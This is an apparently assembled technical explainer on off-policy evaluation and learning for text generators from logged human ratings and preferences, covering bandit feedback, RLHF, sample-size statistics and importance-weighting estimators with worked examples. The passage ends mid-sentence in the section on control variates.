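# Evaluating and Training Text Generators from Logged Human Feedback: Off-Policy and Counterfactual Methods

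## What is recorded when people judge generated text

Off-policy evaluation and off-policy learning, often together called counterfactual methods, are statistical techniques for scoring or training one system with data from another. For systems that generate text, such as machine translators, summarisers and chatbots, the data are human judgements of the output. These judgements are expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for human comparisons of model answers at about half a million dollars, with delivery over about six weeks. The judgements also become outdated quickly, because each concerns a single output of a single system, which the developers may replace a few months later. Counterfactual methods use the old judgements to estimate how people would have judged the new system.

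### One log entry

If a user of a translation service enters the German sentence "Der Zug fällt heute aus", sees "The train is falling out today" and gives it two stars out of five, the service stores the input $x$, the output $y$ that it showed, and the reward $r$, a number that records the user's judgement. A log is a long list of such triples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes logs of this form, with rewards between 0 and 1. Five-point ratings fit that range in equal steps, so one star becomes 0, two stars 0.25 and five stars 1. The log entry for this example does not include the right translation, "The train is cancelled today", or any other translation the service might have shown.

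The service built its sentence one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which a system may treat as "learn" plus "-ing". At each step the system computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens it has already written, then picks one and moves on. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

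$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 make a text with probability 0.18. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each make a text with a probability of about one in 38,000, even though each token was likely. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A text generator is a policy whose actions are entire texts. Kreutzer and colleagues count $30{,}000^{100}$ possible outputs, a number with 448 digits, for a translator with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and room for 100 tokens in its output.

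A system can draw its tokens at random according to these probabilities, or it can always show the most probable output it finds. Commercial translation services usually show only the top translation, as Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) observe in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, because a random draw would sometimes show customers a worse one. Where the system does draw at random, a careful operator adds a fourth field to the log entry for the propensity, which is the probability with which the system produced the output it showed. The propensity is easy to store at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct after the operator retires the system.

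### Forms of feedback

A two-star rating is one of several kinds of feedback a person could have given. A professional translator could have written a reference, which is a correct translation made from scratch. A reference is the most informative form of feedback for a learner (the program whose parameters the feedback will adjust), because training can raise the probability of each of its tokens in turn, but it requires a skilled person for every input. A correction, or post-edit, is nearly as valuable. The user repairs the system's output, and the changed words show where it went wrong.

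A rating is much quicker to give but contains much less information. The learner can infer from two stars that the sentence was poor, but not that "falling out" was the problem. Because ratings have a fixed scale, an operator can average them and compare the averages of different systems.

To record a preference, a rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply is a polite draft apology with a new deadline, and the other is advice to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The rater prefers the apology. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other, and that both may be wrong.

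The cheapest signals to collect are those users give without meaning to judge the text, such as clicks or what they do with the text afterwards. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest counting a translation as a success if the user copies or shares it unchanged, and as a failure if the user edits it. This is only a rough measure, because some people copy a bad translation when they have no time to fix it, and others rewrite a good one to suit their taste.

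Stefan Riezler's 2019 blog post for Heidelberg University, *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, compares the learner to a translation student. The teacher sometimes supplies a model translation, but more often the student hears only how good the attempt was, and not what score a different attempt would have received. This second kind of feedback is called bandit feedback. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) traces the name to a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Ratings and clicks are bandit feedback in this strict sense. A preference reveals a little more because it covers two outputs, but it requires a person to read both.

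### BLEU, the artificial rater

Many experiments in this field used no human raters. Researchers took texts that already had references, hid the references from the learner, and used a formula to score its output in place of a user. For translation the formula was nearly always BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2001. BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in a translation also occur in the reference. According to *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, an online bibliography of translation research, these sequences are typically up to four words long. BLEU combines the four proportions, one for each length, into a single score and lowers the score of translations that are too short. The result lies between 0 and 1, though most papers multiply it by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

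If the reference is "The train is cancelled today", then "The train is falling out today" matches it on four of its six words, two of its five word pairs, one of its four triples and none of its three sequences of four. "Today's train will not run" matches less, sharing no word pairs with the reference, although any traveller would prefer it. Such accidents partly even out over thousands of sentences, which is why BLEU was used for so long to compare whole systems, but it is a crude reward for a single sentence.

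Translation researchers have since moved on to neural metrics, which learn from human ratings, and to language models prompted to act as judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the field's annual competition, uses both, but falls back on a score based on word and character overlap for translation into Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the newer metrics agree poorly with one another. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU matched human rankings of translations from Spanish into Esperanto hardly better than chance. It did moderately well from Esperanto into Spanish, and the neural metrics did clearly better in both directions. A gain of one or two BLEU points in an older experiment is therefore good evidence that a method can learn from the reward it receives, but weaker evidence that readers would have noticed the difference.

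### Logging policy and target policy

Every problem of this kind involves two systems. The logging policy, $\mu$, produced the outputs that people judged. The target policy, $\pi$, is the one the operator wants to assess or improve. What the operator would like to know is its policy value, the average reward it would earn:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

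The formula describes on-policy evaluation, in which we draw an input, generate an output with $\pi$, ask a person to judge it, and average the judgements over many repetitions. Off-policy evaluation estimates the same quantity from judgements of $\mu$'s outputs, and off-policy learning uses those judgements to change the parameters of $\pi$. Lawrence and colleagues call both tasks "counterfactual" because they involve asking how the target policy would have performed if it had been in control while the log was collected. It was not in control, so the answer is always an inference. A badly biased estimate of $V(\pi)$ is useless as a score, but it can still guide learning if it ranks better parameter settings above worse ones.

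A plain average of the logged rewards estimates $V(\mu)$, the value of the old system. Comparing the averages of two logs can also mislead when one system received easier inputs. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a medical example. Of 350 patients with kidney stones who had open surgery, 78% recovered, compared with 83% of 350 who had a less invasive procedure. Yet surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), because doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to the easier cases. A comparison of two translation systems can mislead in the same way if one happened to receive shorter sentences. Random assignment removes this problem, which is the more basic reason for recording propensities. The standard estimators use them to reweight each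 logged reward by how much more or less often the target policy would have produced that output than the old system did.

The operator could test the new system on users, as internet companies routinely do by splitting their users at random between the old version and the new. Bottou and colleagues point out that someone must first build the new version completely, that each experiment typically takes a couple of months, and that traffic is limited. A bad text output can also do harm before anybody notices. Kreutzer and colleagues warn against letting a live system update itself from user feedback, some of which is malicious. They mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users had steered it into abusive posts. An estimate from an existing log needs no new users, and an operator can repeat it for dozens of candidate systems and drop the bad ones before anyone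 reads their output.

### From advertisements to chatbots

Online advertising provided early proof that this could work at scale. On the results pages of the search engine Bing, an advertisement had to clear a minimum score, the reserve, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves by a random factor for each page view, between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases, and logged 22 million pages over five weeks. By reweighting those pages, they estimated how other reserves would have affected clicks and revenue. They also ran a second slice of traffic with reserves about 18% lower, and the figures they measured there closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements per page but did not significantly change clicks or revenue. The case was favourable because they varied only a single number,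 and the log covered its range densely. No log can cover the possible translations of a sentence that densely.

In 2016, Sokolov and colleagues at Heidelberg University and elsewhere introduced bandit feedback to translation. Their method draws a translation at random, receives a score for it, and shifts the system's parameters away from that translation in proportion to how bad it was. They started with a system trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary, using BLEU scores to simulate user feedback. The system's BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 27.1, compared with 28.5 when trained on full references, so training on one score per sentence achieved a little under half of the possible gain. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) then compared several training objectives in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* and found that the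 one based on pairwise preferences converged fastest. In all of this work, the system kept updating from judgements of its own current output. A year later, Lawrence and colleagues trained a translation system on logged feedback to an older system's output and gained up to 2 BLEU points in simulation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people now associate with human judgements, developed separately, beginning with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks with no ready-made score. Such training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch. So they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward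 model then scored everything the agent did. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip.

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs into a score for each item. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every output has a hidden score $\hat r$ and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

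$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only differences between scores matter, adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore rank outputs but have no natural zero, and reading them as ratings between 0 and 1 requires some further reference point.

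*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the scheme to text by collecting human comparisons of summaries, fitting a reward model to them, and training the summariser to score well with that model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) did the same for GPT-3, a general language model, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method later that year. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. According to Lambert, work is moving faster on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Developers still depend on preferences from people or other models when quality is a matter of taste or usefulness.

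Those preferences are also logged data, and some are off-policy. In the summarisation work, people compared summaries written by the current system, its earlier versions, various baselines and humans. Developers prefer comparisons of outputs from the model they are training and call such data "on-policy", but Lambert notes that they use the term loosely, for anything from the same family of models. Strictly, a comparison is off-policy as soon as training has changed the model that wrote the two answers.

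## Statistical theory: why so many human judgements are needed

Operators need many human judgements to measure a system because individual rewards vary so widely that the average of a small sample is unreliable. They also need many to train a system, since each judgement provides so little information about the texts nobody has judged.

### Measuring the difference between two systems

Suppose an operator collects $n$ judgements of an old system and $n$ of a new one, each recorded as a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards have a standard deviation $\sigma$, roughly how far a single reward falls from the average. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, roughly how far chance moves it from the true difference, $\Delta$.

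By convention, the operator accepts the observed difference as real, or statistically significant, only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by that much, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. The test should also succeed when the new system really is better. The probability that it does is its power, and the customary target is 80%. To reach that target, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because chance pulls a result down by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time. The true difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

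$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

This is a special case of the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives for comparing language models. With a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 3,500 judgements per system, or 7,000 in all. On a five-star scale, a difference of 0.02 corresponds to less than a tenth of a star.

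If raters instead compare the two systems' outputs side by side, the operator estimates only one average, the new system's win rate. A yes-or-no outcome near 50% has a variance of 0.25, which replaces $2\sigma^2$. Telling a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 4,900 comparisons.

| Difference to detect | Ratings per system (standard deviation 0.3) | Comparisons, if the difference is in win rate |
|---|---|---|
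| 0.10 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 570 | 790 |
| 0.02 | 3,500 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 14,100 | 19,600 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of judgements needed. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, paid crowd workers about $0.15 to judge a summary. At that price, 7,000 judgements cost about $1,050, and each further version of the system adds $525. That is affordable for an occasional test by crowd workers, but not for frequent tests of text that only a doctor or a professional translator can judge.

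Published evaluations are usually much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed papers from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 69% of the rating experiments used 100 texts or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 survey of evaluation practice, reports a median of 100 texts and finds that only 23% of papers report a statistical significance analysis. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that a comparison of two summarisers one or two points apart in ROUGE, a word-overlap score, has a power of about 20% with 100 texts and 50% with 500. By the formula above, 80% power would take about 1,000 texts.

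Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 100 judgements per system and a true difference of 0.02, the standard error is 0.042, so only an observed difference above 0.083 counts as significant. The study has about a 7% chance of detecting a significant difference in the right direction, and any it detects will be at least four times too large. About one significant result in ten would favour the worse system. Automatic scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. Card and colleagues estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

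### Inputs, outputs and raters

Rewards vary for several reasons. Some inputs are harder than others, a system that draws its words at random writes better and worse outputs for the same input, and raters disagree about the same output. The variance of a reward is the sum of these three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_a^2$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance between inputs, $\sigma_y^2$ the average variance between outputs for one input, and $\sigma_a^2$ the average variance between judgements of one output. If the operator takes $n$ inputs, generates $k$ outputs for each and has $m$ different people judge each output, the variance of the overall average is

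$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_x^2 + \frac{\sigma_y^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{km}\right)$$

Having more people judge the same output reduces only the last term. Generating and judging more outputs for the same input reduces the last two, and only adding inputs reduces all three. The best use of a fixed number of judgements is therefore to collect one each for as many inputs as possible. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to rate the overall quality of summaries, the variance between raters equalled the variance between summaries. At that ratio, the average score from 1,000 summaries judged once each has half the variance of the average from 333 summaries judged three times each. Repeated ratings are still useful for measuring disagreement or spotting careless raters.

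The formula assumes a different rater for each judgement. If the same few people judge everything, their shared tastes do not average out, however many texts they read. Card and colleagues estimated this effect from several large sets of ratings. In their high-variance setting, which they consider typical, the gap between two systems varies across raters with a standard deviation of 0.11. With three raters, that alone produces a standard error of $0.11/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.064. Multiplying by 2.8 gives about 0.18, the smallest difference that three such raters can reliably detect, even with unlimited texts. The most common design in their survey had three ratings per text, which in their simulations was too few to reliably detect differences below 0.2. They recommend more raters per text. Because every rater in their simulations judges every text, this also means more raters overall, which is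 consistent with the advice to spread judgements out.

Always showing the most probable output, as commercial translators do, eliminates $\sigma_y^2$ but can increase $\sigma_x^2$. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the model samples its answers, a third of the variance lies between questions, and repeated draws can average out the rest. If it always gives its more probable answer, it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The total variance is the same, but all of it lies between questions.

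Judging both systems on the same inputs reduces the number of inputs needed, because an input that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Suppose that half of the variance in the earlier example is rater disagreement, and that the quality of the two systems' outputs has a correlation of 0.5. The number needed then falls from 3,500 to about 2,650. Related inputs increase the number needed. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions provided about as much information as one-ninth that number of independent questions. Service logs can have the same problem, since one user may submit fifty sentences from a single document.

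### One number for a whole text

Measuring a system requires estimating only its average reward, but training it requires learning how the reward depends on the text. A 20-word translation with two plausible choices for each word has more than a million versions. Learning is possible only because different texts share words and constructions and the same parameters produce all of them, so a judgement of one text is useful for others.

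The learner also has to work out which part of a text is responsible for its reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If the translation "The train is falling out today" receives a reward of 0.25, any of its words could be at fault. The learner can identify "falling out" as the error only if translations containing it receive lower rewards on average than translations without it.

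The usual training method does this implicitly. It changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the policy value fastest, which is the gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$. The policy value is a sum of rewards weighted by the probabilities of the outputs, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\Big]$$

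where $m$ is now the number of tokens in the output. The learner draws an output, obtains its reward, and raises the probability of every token in it in proportion to that reward. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score function, and the algorithm is known as REINFORCE. The 2016 translation experiments by Sokolov and colleagues used a method of this type. It is right on average, but the same reward multiplies every token, good or bad, so any single estimate is very noisy.

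A small example shows how noisy these gradient estimates are. Suppose a text has $m$ positions, the system picks the right word at each with probability one half, and the reward is the proportion of right words. Each position has one parameter, and increasing it raises the probability of the right word there. The true gradient for that parameter is $1/(4m)$, but an estimate from one judgement has a standard deviation of about $1/4$. Averaging $n$ judgements divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about $m^2$ judgements to reduce it to the size of the gradient, or about 400 for 20 positions and 10,000 for 100.

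The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that the learner raises the probability of better-than-average outputs and lowers that of worse ones. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. In the example, a baseline reduces the number of judgements needed from about $m^2$ to about $m$, or 20 for 20 positions and 100 for 100 positions. These figures assume that raters never disagree. If their judgements of the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the numbers rise to about 80 and 1,700. The increase is larger for the longer text because each word affects the reward less, while raters disagree as much as before.

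A reference translation would settle all the positions at once. As a rough comparison, a rating on a five-star scale contains at most 2.3 bits of information and a preference at most one. The information in a reference depends on how improbable the learner considered it. If the learner gave each of its 20 tokens a probability of one quarter, the reference contains 40 bits. Some of those bits reflect the translator's arbitrary choices between synonyms, so the comparison overstates the reference's useful information. Preferences also fall short of their maximum because raters are inconsistent. If one output has a one-point lead under the Bradley–Terry model and the learner starts with no idea which of the two is better, one comparison supplies only 0.16 bits. The advantage of preferences is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and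 Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

REINFORCE also requires outputs from the current policy, so after each update the learner cannot reuse earlier judgements without some correction.

### How many preferences a learner needs

In RLHF, the reward model supplies the many scores that the gradient requires, so what matters is how many comparisons the reward model needs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answer this for a simplified case. They describe each input and output by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and assume that the hidden Bradley–Terry score is a weighted sum of these features. From $n$ comparisons they estimate the weights and choose a policy $\hat\pi$. If the compared pairs differ at least a little in every direction of the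 feature space, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

The left side is the gap in average score between the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, and the learned one. $C$ is a fixed constant whose value the theorem does not give. $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and it has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. The constant $\gamma$ equals $1/(2 + e^{-LB} + e^{LB})$, where $L$ and $B$ are the greatest allowed lengths of the feature vector and the weight vector. It is small when scores can lie far apart. Raters then choose the better output almost every time, so we can no longer tell from their answers how much better it is. If $LB$ grows from 1 to 5, $1/\gamma^2$ grows from 26 to about 22,600.

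$\Lambda$ is the coverage term, which measures how well the compared pairs reveal the qualities that distinguish the best outputs:

$$\Lambda = \Big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\Big\rVert, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

Here $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two outputs in pair $i$, and $v$ is a fixed reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data. Suppose answers have two features, accuracy and politeness. Every pair in the log differs by one unit in accuracy, but only one pair in a hundred differs by one unit in politeness, and the two differences are unrelated. If the best answers are one unit more polite than ordinary ones and equally accurate, $\Lambda$ is 10, whereas it would be 1 if every pair also differed by one unit in politeness. The required number of comparisons grows with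 $\Lambda^2$, so this log needs a hundred times as many.

For a gap of $\varepsilon$, the bound requires a number of comparisons proportional to $\Lambda^2 d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$. The sample size for measuring a system also grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, but it does not depend on $d$, which is large in language models. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of sensible texts may vary in far fewer directions. The theorem also holds the features fixed, whereas developers adjust them during training. The bound therefore indicates how the requirement grows but cannot predict how many comparisons a real project needs. Growth with $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case, because Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can then do better than a gap proportional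 to $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

The guarantee applies only to a pessimistic learner, which considers all the reward weights that fit the data reasonably well and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward under those weights is highest. This steers it away from outputs the log hardly covers. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible outputs in which a learner that relies only on its best estimate of the weights has an expected gap of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it receives.

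In practice, RLHF penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that with this penalty the number of judgements needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The number is smaller because the penalised objective curves around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. However, $\varepsilon$ now measures the distance to the best penalised policy, which may be worse than the best policy overall. Coverage still matters, but *On the Optimal Sample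 Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that the log has to cover only the outputs of the optimal policy, not those of every possible policy.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from a fixed log with learning from repeated collection. Coverage here is the largest ratio, over all directions in the feature space, of the variance of the target policy's outputs to that of the sampling policy's. In the worst case, a learner with a fixed log needs a number of comparisons proportional to coverage times $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in the policy's parameters. A learner that collects a new batch from its latest policy after each update needs a number proportional to coverage times $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, because each batch comes from a policy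 closer to the target. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors are 10,000 and 4.6. This strongly favours fresh data where labels are quick to obtain, for example from another model, but with human raters each round adds a delay.

### Choosing what to have judged

An operator who can choose which outputs people judge can improve coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pairs whose feature differences are least represented in earlier comparisons. If half the pairs in the politeness example differed only in accuracy and half only in politeness, $\Lambda^2$ would fall from 100 to 2, and the required number of comparisons would fall by a factor of 50.

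Classical experimental design aims to reduce uncertainty about the weights or about the least certain prediction. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that it ignores which answers are already clear. If one output leads another by somewhere between 1 and 5 points, the winner is clear despite the large uncertainty, whereas a lead between −0.3 and 0.3 is less uncertain but leaves the winner unknown. Their methods therefore concentrate on near-ties, and needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

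Their aim, however, is to predict the winner of every pair, even though confusing two nearly equal outputs does little harm to a policy. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that questions should instead narrow down which policies could still be the best. They tested this on general decision-making tasks, not text, but the reasoning also applies to text when the purpose is to train a policy. In text generation, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that actively chosen pairs produced stronger models than pairs chosen by fixed rules, and that picking the best response differs from picking the most informative pair.

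The largest reported reduction in labels is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of RLHF on a fixed set of 200,000. Their system chose informative comparisons, but it also updated both models as labels arrived and changed the training signal, so the tenfold reduction is not due to selection alone. They extrapolate that the reduction would be a thousandfold at one million labels.

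Near-ties and unusual outputs selected for judgement are not a random sample of what the system produces, so their average reward is not the policy value. The operator can later use these judgements to measure that value only by recording the probability of selecting each item and weighting the judgements accordingly.

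## Estimation theory: how judgements of one system can be reused for another

The standard estimators reweight the logged judgements, predict the missing ones with a reward model, or do both.

Suppose an input has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. The old system usually writes A, and the new one usually writes C, which people like better.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging probability, $\mu$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
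| Target probability, $\pi$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean reward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Importance weight, $\pi/\mu$ | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward model's guess, $\hat r$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The true value of the new system is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.71. The operator knows both sets of probabilities but not the mean rewards, and has ten logged judgements. On average, such a log contains 6 A, 3 B and 1 C, but the counts vary by chance. C appears twice in about 19% of such logs and is absent from 35%. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume for now that raters never disagree, so every judgement equals the mean reward of its output.

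### Predicting rewards or reweighting them

The direct method ignores the log and averages the reward model's predictions over the target policy's outputs:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)$$

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the operator generates some outputs with the new system and averages their predicted rewards. Predictions take little compute, so the operator can average enough of them to make the variance small. In the example, if the operator fitted the reward model to other data, the estimate is 0.68 whatever the log contains.

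The error of −0.03 is the reward model's average error on the target policy's outputs, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - r]$, and making more predictions cannot reduce it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that developers usually fit the reward model without knowing the target policy. The model may therefore be most accurate on outputs like A, which dominate the log, even though the target policy's value depends mainly on C.

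Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no reward model. It multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight, $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, and averages the results:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

This estimator is unbiased because the logging probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w\,r] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

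The cancellation requires correct propensities and a logging policy that gives some probability to every output the target policy might produce. The log of 6 A, 3 B and 1 C gives (6 × 1/3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.9)/10 = 0.71, which is the target policy's true average reward. With 5 A, 3 B and 2 C, the estimate is 1.15, which is impossible for an average of rewards between 0 and 1. With 7 A and 3 B, it is 0.27. An estimate from a single log can therefore be too inaccurate to use, even though the estimates are correct on average.

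The variance of IPS is $(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2r^2] - V(\pi)^2)/n$. Because the weight is squared, C contributes nearly all of this variance, although it makes up only a tenth of the log. With ten judgements, the standard error is 0.40.

### Limiting the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap each weight at a constant $M$, a method called clipping. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, write the clipped estimator as

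$$\hat V_M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{M, w_i\}\,r_i$$

A cap of 3 reduces the weight of C from 5 to 3. The three logs then give estimates of 0.53, 0.79 and 0.27, and the average over many logs is 0.53, so clipping introduces a bias of −0.18. With ten judgements, clipping reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error of plain IPS from 0.40 to 0.30. With a hundred, it increases the error from 0.13 to 0.20. The cap should therefore rise as the log grows.

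Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The expected value of a weight is $\sum_y \mu\,(\pi/\mu) = 1$, so in a large log the two denominators are nearly the same. In a small log, the average weight shows whether the sample happens to contain too many or too few outputs with large weights. It is 1.47 when C appears twice and 0.53 when C is absent. Dividing by the average weight lowers the first estimate from 1.15 to 0.78 and raises the second from 0.27 to 0.51.

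Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, note two advantages of self-normalisation. The estimate always lies within the range of the observed rewards, and adding a constant to every reward raises the estimate by the same amount. Plain IPS has neither property: adding 0.1 to every reward in the log with two Cs would raise its estimate by 0.147. The self-normalised estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. Self-normalisation also cannot supply missing information. If the log contains only A and B, the estimate is a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.6, so no weighting can bring it to 0.71.

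The same paper gives an approximate variance for this estimator, $\sum_i w_i^2 (r_i - \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}})^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$. If all the squared deviations equal $\sigma^2$, this becomes $\sigma^2/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, where

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is the effective sample size. For the log with one C, it is 100/28.7, or about 3.5, so the ten weighted judgements are about as informative as three or four equally weighted ones.

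Effective sample size can be misleadingly high. When C is absent, the remaining weights are all small and fairly similar, so the effective sample size rises to 7.5, even though this log is the least informative of the three. An operator should therefore also check the average weight. In theory it should be 1, but here it is 0.53, which suggests that the log lacks outputs the new system favours.

### Control variates

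A control variate is a quantity that varies with the one we want to estimate and whose true average we know. If it is too high in a sample, the estimate is probably too high as well, and we can adjust for that. The average weight is a control variate because its true value is 1. Self-normalisation divides the estimate by the average weight, while an additive control variate adjusts the estimate by subtraction.

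Let $X_i = w_i r_i$ be the weighted reward, and let $Y_i$ be some other quantity with known mean $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. For any fixed coefficient $c$, the estimate

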